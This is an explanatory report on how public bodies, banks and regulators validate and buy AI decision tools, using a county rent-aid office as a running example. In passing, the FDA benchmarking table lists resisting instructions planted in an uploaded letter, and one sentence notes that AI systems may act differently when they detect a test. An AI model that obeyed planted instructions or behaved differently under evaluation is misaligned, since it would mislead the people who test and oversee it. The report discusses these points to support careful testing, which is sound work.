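Britain and Canada kept AI inside their general rules for models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, covers banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The Authority expects these banks to have their models independently validated and to name a senior manager who answers for model risk. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions will apply its Guideline E-23 from May 2027 to all the institutions it regulates, including insurers. The guideline's definition of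 a model includes AI and machine learning. Neither regulator makes an exception for generative AI, so banks under either set of rules have to work out how to validate a language model using principles written mainly for conventional models.

### The applicants a lender refuses

The table of defaults covers only the 6,000 people who got a loan. The bank refused the other 4,000, so its records will never show whether they would have repaid. If the bank had lent to all 10,000 applicants, the default rate would have been 4.5% if all of those 4,000 had repaid and 44.5% if none had. If a correct decision means approving someone who repays or refusing someone who would have defaulted, the bank decided correctly in between 55.5% and 95.5% of cases, and its outcomes data cannot narrow that range.

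Most lenders rely on assumptions to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The lowest approved band defaulted at 16.5%, so the 4,000 refused applicants, who scored lower still, might have defaulted at 25%. At that rate, refusing them made commercial sense, because it is well above the bank's 13% break-even rate, but 3,000 of them would have repaid. This estimate extends the model's pattern to people on whom nobody has tested it. If an earlier system turned away nearly all self-employed applicants, the bank has almost no record of how they repay, and a new model built on its loans will have the same gap. Regulation B's first condition refers to creditworthy and non-creditworthy *applicants*, though a lender observes repayment only from people who received credit.

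Some lenders buy credit records to see how refused applicants repaid loans from other companies. This helps, but the people who found another lender were probably better risks than those who didn't. The best way to avoid this bias is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. With 200 such loans and a 25% default rate, the bank could estimate the rate to within about six percentage points. On the earlier figures, it would lose about $165,000. That is cheap if the test reveals thousands of profitable customers, but the test may only confirm what the bank already believed.

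### Rent aid without a repayment record

The rent-aid office has a different gap in its records. It can find out if a court later evicts a family it refused, but when it pays a family's arrears and they stay, nobody knows whether they would have kept their home anyway.

Suppose the office follows the model's recommendations, approving the 12,000 households it rated as more at risk and refusing the other 8,000. Within six months, courts evict 360 of the approved households (3%) and 400 of the refused ones (5%). These records don't show whether the approved households were evicted less often because of the aid or because they were at lower risk to begin with. If 10% of them would have lost their homes without the money, the model chose well and the aid prevented 840 evictions. If only 3% would have, the aid went to families at lower risk than those refused.

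Eviction is also a slow and disputed measure. A case can take months to reach judgment, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. A family that moves in with relatives before the hearing won't appear in the court's figures, although most people would say it has lost its home. Caseworkers may also disagree about whether to help the family closest to eviction first or one that could recover with a single payment.

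The office can still check much of the work without waiting for outcomes. A second caseworker can establish the correct household income, arrears and address from the documents the same day. This check compares the work with a standard rather than an outcome, but the standard is what matters for eligibility rules. The check cannot validate the judgement of how close a household is to losing its home.

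If the fund can't cover every borderline household, the office could gather some of the missing evidence by helping households in clear emergencies first and choosing among the rest by lottery, which is arguably no less fair than first come, first served. It could then see whether unaided families with higher risk scores were evicted more often. With 300 unaided families and an eviction rate of 9%, it would have 27 evictions to study, too few to fill a table like the bank's. Several counties could pool their results if they used the same configuration. Each would have to save the model's score and version number on the day of the decision, because a score that staff reconstruct after an eviction isn't a prediction.

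## Public procurement: specifications, acceptance tests and remedies

Even without repayment records, the rent-aid office can specify what it is buying, check whether the vendor delivered it, and refuse to pay if it did not. Public buyers do this for purchases as different as boots and bridges, and their rules divide a purchase into steps. Some steps produce evidence about the tool, some about the seller, and others only settle who bears the loss if the tool fails.

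| Step | What the rent-aid office would do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | State the task, the kinds of file and the highest acceptable error rate | A standard for later tests |
| Evaluation of bids | Read the proposals and run the tools on its own files | Evidence about the seller from the proposals, and about the tool from the runs |
| Demonstration | Watch the tool handle realistic files | Weak evidence about the tool |
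| Past performance | Question earlier customers | Evidence about the seller |
| Acceptance test | Test the delivered configuration against the requirement | Strong evidence about the tool |
| Payment | Hold back part of the fee until results are in | A remedy |
| Warranty | Claim repair or money if the tool falls short | A remedy |
| Termination | End the contract | A remedy |

### The requirement

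A vendor can fail an acceptance test only if the contract describes it. If a county asks for "an AI solution to streamline eligibility", almost any product will meet the specification. The county could test the product if the contract instead required a tool that applies the county's July rules to files in English and Spanish and gives a wrong recommendation on fewer than 1% of them.

In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told federal agencies to start by bringing together staff with different expertise, such as purchasing, technology, privacy and law. Agencies must judge at this stage whether the tool is likely to be high-impact and, when practicable, tell bidders. He also strongly encouraged agencies to specify the results they want and leave the method to the vendor, because results give an agency something to measure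 before and after it signs the contract.

These steps happen only when the county decides to buy something. If a routine update adds a "recommend a decision" button to its existing case-management software, the county writes no requirement, receives no bids and runs no test. Vought advises agencies to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features, and the county could put the same term in its ordinary software contracts.

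### Bids, demonstrations and references

A written bid is the vendor's own account of its product. Since December 2025, federal agencies buying a language model have also had to request some standard documents. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, lists four items:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
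- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and benchmark scores
- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that break the principles

The principles come from an executive order that requires language models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The documents were not meant to show that a model can decide benefit claims, and the scores on a model card do not cover the county's configuration. The acceptable use policy is useful because it is the closest thing a general-purpose model has to a medical device's statement of intended use. If the developer forbids benefit decisions without human review, a county that lets the model decide is using it in a way the developer does not support.

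Agencies may ask for more, including details of any instructions, filters or extra training a vendor has added to another company's model. This is the information the county most needs, because those additions make up much of its configuration. But Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can disclose depends on how much the original developer cooperates.

A demonstration gives the buyer a first look at the tool, usually on files the vendor chose. Federal agencies should, where practicable, ask for demonstrations that closely match real working conditions. When they compare proposals, they must test the products themselves to the greatest extent practicable. The county could give three finalists the same 300 files without the answers, then test the winner on new files in case it won by luck. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing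 agency, opened USAi, a platform where federal staff can try several companies' models. Such trials can help an agency choose a model, but they don't test whatever a vendor later builds around it.

References from earlier customers show whether a vendor delivers on time, repairs faults and admits mistakes. But as evidence about the tool, they have the same weaknesses as testimonials for a hiring test. Buyers also tend not to share what they learn. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. Vought had already told GSA to build a shared library of tools and contract language, but only federal executive agencies can use it, so the county can't.

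### The acceptance test

The acceptance test provides the best evidence in the sequence, because the buyer runs it on the delivered configuration while the buyer can still refuse to pay. Passing the test also matters legally, because under the long-standing federal inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud. A buyer that accepts software after checking only that it opens files and prints letters may struggle to complain later about the software's decisions.

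The terms of the acceptance test determine how the buyer and vendor share the risk of a wrong result. Suppose the contract uses the earlier plan for "under 1%", which allows two errors in 630 files. The county is well protected against a bad tool, because one with a true error rate of 1% has only about a 5% chance of passing. But a tool with a rate of 0.5%, half the contract's limit, has only a 39% chance. A sensible vendor would refuse such a term or charge for the risk, unless its tool's true rate was near 0.2%, which would give it an 87% chance of passing.

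A larger test is fairer to the vendor and no riskier for the county. With 1,700 files and up to ten errors allowed, the tool with a 1% error rate still passes about 5% of the time, while the one with a 0.5% rate passes about 76% of the time. The larger test takes more of the caseworkers' time, since they have to establish the right answer for each extra file.

Vought sets three useful conditions for the test data in federal evaluations: the agency must choose it, it should resemble the data the tool will meet in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Vendors must allow the time and access needed for an independent evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the test instead, but it must then supervise closely and, if practicable, demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. A county without technical staff could do most of this by withholding a set of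 old applications from the vendor and having two caseworkers agree on the correct answers.

### Payment, warranty and termination

The buyer learns nothing new about the tool from the remaining steps, though a vendor's willingness to offer a warranty may be a sign of quality. These steps motivate the vendor only if somebody measures performance. For example, if a vendor promises to refund a fifth of its fee whenever wrong denials exceed 1%, a county that does not count wrong denials cannot claim the refund.

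Federal contracts must therefore let the agency monitor and evaluate the tool regularly, such as every quarter. Vought also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet a performance standard before installing a new version, and to restore the old version if the new one falls short. He warns agencies to consider carefully whether the measures behind any bonus match the programme's purpose. If the county paid for each file closed, the vendor would earn as much from a quick denial as from a correct one.

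A warranty usually covers the buyer's losses, up to a limit. Suppose the vendor's liability is capped at its annual fee of $150,000, and the tool wrongly denies 100 families $3,000 each. The families lose $300,000, twice the limit, not including the cost of any evictions. They are not parties to the contract, so the county would have to find them and pay them itself.

Terminating the contract stops further harm from the tool, but the county still has to do the work the tool was doing. Vought asks agencies to decide in advance, where practical, what would make them stop using a tool, such as a rise in cost or a fall in performance. They should also secure their data and the right to move it, so that changing vendors does not become too expensive.

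### What federal agencies had to do by April 2026

A well-run purchase can still put an untested tool into use if the buyer skips its own checks. To prevent this, OMB's separate rules on the use of high-impact AI require an agency to test the tool before launch in a way that reflects expected real-world results. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, the quality of its data, its possible effects on people's rights and the expected benefit compared with the existing process. For the rent-aid office, that comparison would mean measuring the caseworkers' error rate as well as the model's. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

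After launch, the agency must watch for harm, train the staff who operate the tool and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices and must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

The rules allow two exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and staff apply the safeguards where practicable. The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of its waivers, or state publicly that it has none. A county told that a federal agency already uses a system can therefore ask whether the agency waived the testing.

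Putting the rules into practice has been slow and sometimes confusing. The Federation of American Scientists writes in *Emerging Technology* that adding AI guidance to general purchasing rules can leave agencies and vendors unsure at what point in a purchase to assess risk and impact. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies for language models by 11 March 2026, but the Department of Energy's acquisition letter on the subject is dated May 2026.

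### GSA's contract clause

GSA has tried to make some of these duties standard contract terms. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have let the government test a deployed system at any time with its own benchmarks, without revealing them to the contractor. The contractor would have had to provide a way to run those tests automatically, disclose within 30 days of the award every AI system it used on the contract, and, on request, provide documents on known biases, limitations and performance.

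Unannounced tests on hidden questions are a strong form of evidence, because a vendor can't prepare the model for them. Vendors objected mainly to other terms in the GSA's March draft contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose and prohibited foreign AI components. It also made contractors liable for the cost of removing a system that broke the neutrality and truthfulness principles. The draft set no limit on that liability and gave contractors no time to correct the fault.

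GSA published a milder draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August (Federal Register notice). The draft narrowed the licence, protected trade secrets, capped liability and required written notice before termination for cause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, still expected "substantial obligations" for contractors. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several changes but called the duties passed down to developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, unworkable. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

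GSA then issued the clause as a *class deviation*, a policy that departs from its normal regulations without waiting for formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide contracts on 6 November, and formal rulemaking will follow (the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026).

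*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final text keeps the government's right to run automated assessments and to suspend use at any time. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately, and must give notice within seven days of a material change that makes outputs materially more biased, less safe or less truthful. At the county's pace, the office would decide about 400 applications in those seven days.

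The clause sets no limit on errors, which is a large gap for a buyer delegating decisions. An agency has to write that limit into its own order. The financial remedy is also small, because the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause is capped at 25% of the affected order, or $50,000 on a $200,000 order.

### Canadian and European purchasing tools

Canada puts more of the burden on the buyer. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels before it goes into use. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. From the second level up, the department must get a review from outside or internal experts and publish at least a summary of it.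 If the software is proprietary, the department must keep the right to access and test it for purposes such as audits and court cases.

The levels depend on how serious and reversible the effects are. Wrongly refusing rent aid can lead to an eviction that is hard to undo, so the rent-aid model would probably reach the third level. At that level, the county could not let the model decide alone, whatever its test results.

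The European Union's model contract clauses for AI have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission prepared the clauses and updated them in March 2025. The full version commits the supplier to risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, and lets the buyer audit compliance. The clauses are voluntary. They leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so if that contract is weak, the buyer has little means of enforcing the supplier's commitments.

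The county could sensibly use the Canadian levels to decide how much checking it needs and the European clauses to get the documents and access the checking requires.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to replace an old mainframe that handled unemployment benefits. MiDAS cost about $47 million. It also searched for fraud, and until August 2015 it could issue a fraud finding against a claimant without any employee reading the file.

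In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' allegations that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $7,800 in six weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven would appear to have earned $600 in every week. The claimants alleged that MiDAS then sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and could treat silence as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

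Software like this can pass a functional acceptance test because it takes in claims, matches them with employers' records, applies its formula and sends letters. The missing check was a comparison of its fraud findings with those of a trained investigator who had read the whole file.

The state made that comparison only after claimants sued in 2015. Its review, completed in 2017, covered 40,195 fully automated fraud findings and reversed 85% of them. It also reversed 44% of another 22,589 findings in which an employee was involved. These figures show that having an employee involved was a poor safeguard, but they do not measure how much the employees helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

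Reviewing a few dozen files before the launch would have taken an afternoon and revealed enough errors to stop it. At an error rate of 85%, even three randomly chosen cases have a 99.7% chance of including at least one wrong finding.

Claimants bore the losses first, when the state seized their wages and tax refunds. The state had repaid about $21 million by August 2017 and agreed to another $20 million settlement in 2022. Remedies in the state's vendor contracts could at best have compensated the state, years after some claimants had gone bankrupt.

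### When the model disappears

A tool that passes every test can still become unavailable. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. In October, Lawfare described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

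If the rent-aid model had been built on one of them, the office would have lost it for about 12 working days, during which nearly 1,000 applications arrive. Ten caseworkers could have decided them by hand. But if the county had cut its staff to four after buying the model, about 600 households would still have been waiting when the outage ended, including some whose court dates fell during it. The vendor would probably have owed nothing, because contracts commonly excuse a seller when a government order prevents delivery.

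Planned replacements are easier to manage. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer both the old and new models for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The county receives about 1,700 applications in 30 days, just enough for the larger acceptance test described above, but 15 days would be too short. The county could test faster by running each new version on a locked set of past files with agreed answers, provided it updates the answers when the rules change.

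That locked set would also help in an emergency, because the county could use it to test another company's model within days if the vendor had to switch. Vought tells federal agencies to keep the components needed to run and monitor a system available for as long as necessary, but a vendor that rents its model from another company can't fully promise this. The surest fallback is caseworkers who can still do the job. If they independently decide 12 randomly chosen files a day, as proposed in the earlier audit plan, they stay in practice while they check the model.

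## Whether examinations can qualify a general-purpose model, and for how long

The county can run an acceptance test because its old files resemble the ones it will receive next year. Many buyers of general-purpose models have no comparable records. A clinic that offers patients a medical chatbot can't know in advance what they will type, and each reply influences the next message. If a patient could answer each of ten questions in five materially different ways, there would be nearly 10 million possible conversations.

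Makers of ordinary medical software test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. In August 2026, the FDA acknowledged that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs may be "too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

If a chatbot makes no errors in 299 randomly drawn conversations, that supports an error rate under 1%, whether 10,000 conversations are possible or 10 billion. But the sample has to come from the conversations the chatbot will really have, and before launch there are none. Many answers also have no single correct form to score, and a sample of 299 is unlikely to include the rare conversation in which the chatbot misses a heart attack. Several doctors and lawyers have therefore suggested examining and licensing such a model as if it were a new doctor, who also faces an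 unpredictable range of cases.

### FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026

FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adapts this idea to device law. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In it, FDA proposes no policy change and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approach. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

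FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts. Its four steps are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

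FDA would look at what a function does in practice. An instruction is still an instruction if it adds "talk to your doctor", and a conversation that starts with general information can end up directing treatment. The same output may also be riskier for a patient than for a doctor, or for a generalist than for a specialist, because the less expert reader is less able to spot a mistake. FDA says the evidence could increase with risk but does not say how much it would expect in each part of the grid, which Covington points out is a large gap.

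The examination has two parts. The first, which FDA calls *benchmarking*, consists of large numbers of tests outside the clinic. FDA lists ten elements of benchmarking, and a maker would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. Most have a close equivalent in the rent-aid office.

| FDA's element | What testers would probe | Rent-aid equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Emergencies missed, and false alarms | Passing on a file with a court date this week |
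| Staying within scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, needless refusals | Ignoring an instruction planted in an uploaded letter |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence on disputed or outdated facts | Flagging an income table that may be old |
| Knowledge and task fidelity | Use of current guidelines | Applying July's income limit |
| Gathering information | Missing questions, premature conclusions | Asking for the missing page of a bank statement |
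| Quantitative analysis | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Converting weekly wages to monthly income |
| Communication | Clarity, coercive language, encouragement of over-reliance | Explaining a denial so that the applicant can answer it |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs | Giving the same answer when pages arrive out of order |
| Subgroup performance | Dialects, literacy, demographic groups | Equal accuracy on Spanish documents |
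| Agentic conduct | Tool errors, checks before irreversible steps | Stopping for a caseworker before sending a denial |

The law firm WSGR explains that testers would examine the configuration the maker intends to deploy, not just the underlying model. The maker would set its methods and pass marks in advance and use markers independent of both itself and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same independence rule to a language model that marks the answers. This rule removes one conflict of interest but does not prevent the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found in model judges. Having people mark a sample of the answers could reveal those mistakes.

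The second part, *clinical confirmation*, has five forms, in rising order of rigour:

1. a retrospective test on real patients' past inputs
2. shadow deployment, which is a shadow trial in a live clinic
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. review of real cases by clinicians, who may or may not know which answers came from the device
5. a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment

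A device would not always need a prospective study. The county could cheaply run equivalents of the retrospective test and the shadow deployment with its own files and staff.

FDA has not settled what counts as passing. It suggests comparing many devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. These standards differ because a panel can catch its members' mistakes, while half of all clinicians do worse than the median. FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get, which may mean a long wait or no care at all. The rent-aid office would similarly have to choose between comparing the model with two careful caseworkers and a supervisor, or with one ordinary caseworker.

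In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz 2026), a device-regulation specialist argues that FDA skipped a step that comes before setting pass marks. A maker normally derives those marks from written requirements for the product, and FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. The county has an advantage because its eligibility rules already define a correct decision for most of the work.

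### Accepting more uncertainty before launch

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance.

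Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. This argument is persuasive for a product that changes often, but monitoring finds errors only after someone has been exposed to them.

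The county can roughly estimate the effect of testing less before launch and auditing more afterward. Suppose it requires the model to process 59 files without error before launch, instead of 299, and the model's true error rate is 4%. The model has about a 9% chance of passing the short test and almost no chance of passing the long one. If it passes and a caseworker independently checks 12 of the 80 files each day, the caseworker will find about five errors in the first ten working days. If the true error rate were 1%, five errors in 120 files would occur less than 1% of the time, so the office would have good reason to stop using the model. By then, the model would have decided 800 applications and got about 32 wrong. That may be acceptable if the office can quickly find and reverse those decisions, but the same approach would be a poor choice for decisions about evictions or strokes.

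The trade also works only if the monitoring takes place. Lenz reports that FDA has made a similar offer before, in guidance on other devices, but has been reluctant to follow through. MedTech Dive reports that medical device lobby groups opposed universal monitoring requirements in an earlier FDA consultation. If a regulator accepted less evidence before launch and then failed to secure the monitoring, it would not get the later evidence meant to make up for the gap.

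FDA received more than 500 comments on the August paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid in principle but says it gives makers and reviewers no consistent way to place a device on it. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, fears that slight changes in how a device is described will greatly change the burden on its maker. It also rejects the idea of general "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks under stated conditions, with a record of where the system fails. Its members would gain from narrower tests, but the advice is sound for buyers, who need to know whether the model can do a particular job.

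Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers know the model best, but they cannot test how it works with a hospital's records and staff unless that hospital takes part. Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

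### The argument for licensing a model

The FDA took its approach partly from recent proposals to license clinical AI. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argued that device rules suit narrow, well-defined tools but fit language models poorly. Under their plan, developers would obtain a licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would define the model's scope of practice, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working*. The model would also undergo a period of supervised practice and regular retesting.

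Bakul Patel of Google and the health-policy scholar David Blumenthal proposed certification exams, supervision similar to a medical residency, and periodic recertification for generative AI health tools (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). They see this as professional oversight rather than device regulation.

The most concrete plan for licensing medical AI comes from Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, who published it in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, with the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed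 its cases. The licence would cover defined tasks in that clinic, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing, and would expire after one or two years.

The reasoning behind these plans has four steps:

1. Medical boards license doctors who have not met every kind of case.
2. They can do so because exams and supervised practice predict how a doctor will handle new cases.
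3. A model's exam scores and supervised work predict its later work in the same way.
4. A licensing body can therefore license a model that has not met every kind of case.

Medical boards license doctors without seeing them handle every kind of case. Exams do predict how doctors will perform, but it is easy to overstate how well, since even good hiring tests predict performance only moderately. To compensate, medicine also requires years of supervised practice, in which senior doctors see how a trainee reasons, asks for help and responds to correction.

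Supervising a model for as long may be harder. Chevon Rariy, a doctor who advises the FDA on digital health, told Craven that burnt-out clinicians cannot realistically audit every output of an AI system. If reviewers start approving cases without reading them, their agreement with the model is very little evidence that it is reliable, however long the supervised period lasts.

### Whether a model's scores predict its work

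An exam can be short because human abilities tend to go together. A candidate who can work out a kidney patient's dose can almost certainly read a date, notice that a page is missing and remember what the patient said a minute ago. Examiners don't test these skills because nearly everyone who reaches the exam has them, but they can't assume that a model does.

OpenAI's own research agents are uneven in ability, even within the ordinary work of an AI laboratory. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but at only 25% of tasks in writing code that serves models to users. A manager who had tested the agents only on monitoring would have greatly overestimated their success at writing serving code.

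People's abilities are uneven too, and few surgeons would make good psychiatrists. Licensing bodies deal with this through specialties, because long experience has shown where human competence usually ends. A model's competence may end in different places. The rent-aid model might handle a complicated trust fund correctly but misread a payslip photographed sideways, even though any caseworker would find the payslip easier.

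Scores also depend on the set-up in which a model is tested. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. The test's organisers verified both results, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Neither score measures how the model would perform in a benefits office with a vendor's instructions and a folder of local rules. The gap weakens the case for licensing a base model on its own, and supports the FDA's plan to test the finished product.

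*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. The model may then score well without understanding the subject, like a student who has seen the exam paper. Training data can include much of the public internet, where exam questions and worked answers are common. Innolitics reports that the FDA named contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, along with a lack of representativeness and *saturation*, where most models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them.

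Researchers can estimate how much contamination inflates a score by writing new questions to match an old test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, but many of the strongest models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. The inflation therefore varies from model to model, and a buyer can't work out its size from the score alone.

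A secret test at first prevents developers from training models on its questions. The FDA asks whether independent bodies could hold test sets that developers never see. But anyone who tests a hosted model sends the questions to the company that runs it. The contract should therefore bar that company from training on them, and testers should replace some of the questions each year.

Even a secret, uncontaminated test may measure the wrong ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They found recurring weaknesses in how designers defined the ability in question, chose the tasks and scored the answers that undermined the conclusions people drew. Like a hiring test, a licensing exam for models would need evidence linking its scores to the work, such as a study showing that models with higher scores later made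 fewer mistakes with real patients. The exams that Bergman and colleagues propose were built to predict how well people who had been through medical school would work, and we can't assume that they predict the same for models.

### Testing the deployed configuration thousands of times

Supporters of licensing can reply that a model is in some ways much easier to examine than a person. A doctor sits an exam once, on a few hundred questions, in a room unlike a clinic, whereas a model can work through 10,000 simulated cases overnight in the exact configuration the clinic will use. Examiners can vary the wording, the order of the pages and the patient's dialect, and can check details such as whether the model reads dates correctly. They can also repeat a case after changing one detail, which no medical board could do with a candidate who remembers the first attempt.

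This advantage answers much of the worry about uneven ability, provided that testers think of the right variations. But the number of runs can mislead. Suppose the county takes 100 real files and has software rewrite each one 100 ways. If errors on versions of the same file have a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 runs are worth about as much as 198 unrelated files, by the design-effect formula. If none of the runs had an error, the test would support an error rate under 1.5%, not the 0.03% the county would get by treating the runs as independent. The county needs more real files to learn about more kinds of household.

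Simulated cases also reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote them. WSGR notes that FDA asks makers how they would account for differences between synthetic and real data. If a simulator never produces a grandmother answering on a patient's behalf, testers will not learn what the chatbot does when one appears. Systems may also behave differently when they can detect a test, so test cases should look as much like ordinary work as possible.

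A weaker version of the licensing argument is still consistent with these points. Exams in the deployed configuration can eliminate bad products cheaply and show where a good one is likely to fail, but they can't replace checking a random sample of real cases from the place of use, done by someone who has not seen the model's answers. Bergman similarly considers local validation essential in hospitals. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, to show that good results reported by a vendor may not hold for a hospital's own patients.

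### How long a result lasts

After passing an exam, a doctor changes slowly, by learning and forgetting, and medical recertification is designed for that kind of change. An AI model can be replaced overnight by one that has not been tested.

The buyer may not notice the replacement, because the caseworkers' screen looks the same whichever version is running. The county's vendor sends each file to the company that runs the model, along with the name of the model it wants. Some names refer to whichever version the company currently recommends, so the model changes whenever the company recommends a new one. Other names refer to one fixed version, and using one of these is called *version pinning*.

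Pinning prevents many surprises, but it keeps only the model unchanged. The vendor can still rewrite the model's instructions, and the company that runs the model may adjust the filters around it. Companies also retire pinned versions to free computers for new models. The county should therefore ask which version the vendor has pinned, the earliest date it could be retired, how much notice the vendor will receive and pass on, and whether the old and new versions will both be available long enough to compare them. If the vendor can't answer, the county has no basis for assuming that last month's test still applies.

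An update can change a model's accuracy considerably. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to versions of GPT-4 from March and June of that year. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version responded less well to prompts to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same months. Those models are long out of date, but instructions tuned to one version can still stop working on the next.

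More recent updates have often raised average performance substantially, as GPT-5.5 did over GPT-5.2 on Princeton's airline tasks. But a higher average does not show whether the newer model fails on tasks the older one handled, and a buyer may have built its procedures around the older model's weaknesses.

Suppose the rent-aid office lets the model decide the files where it reports high confidence and sends the rest to caseworkers. A new version makes fewer mistakes overall but reports high confidence on almost every file.

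| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations in 20,000 files | 1,000 | 600 |
| Files the model settles alone | 14,000 | 19,000 |
| Wrong decisions among those | 70 | 400 |

The new version is better by the usual measure, but nearly six times as many households get a wrong decision that nobody reviews. This is a realistic danger, because Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the latest models had become less predictable on one set of tasks.

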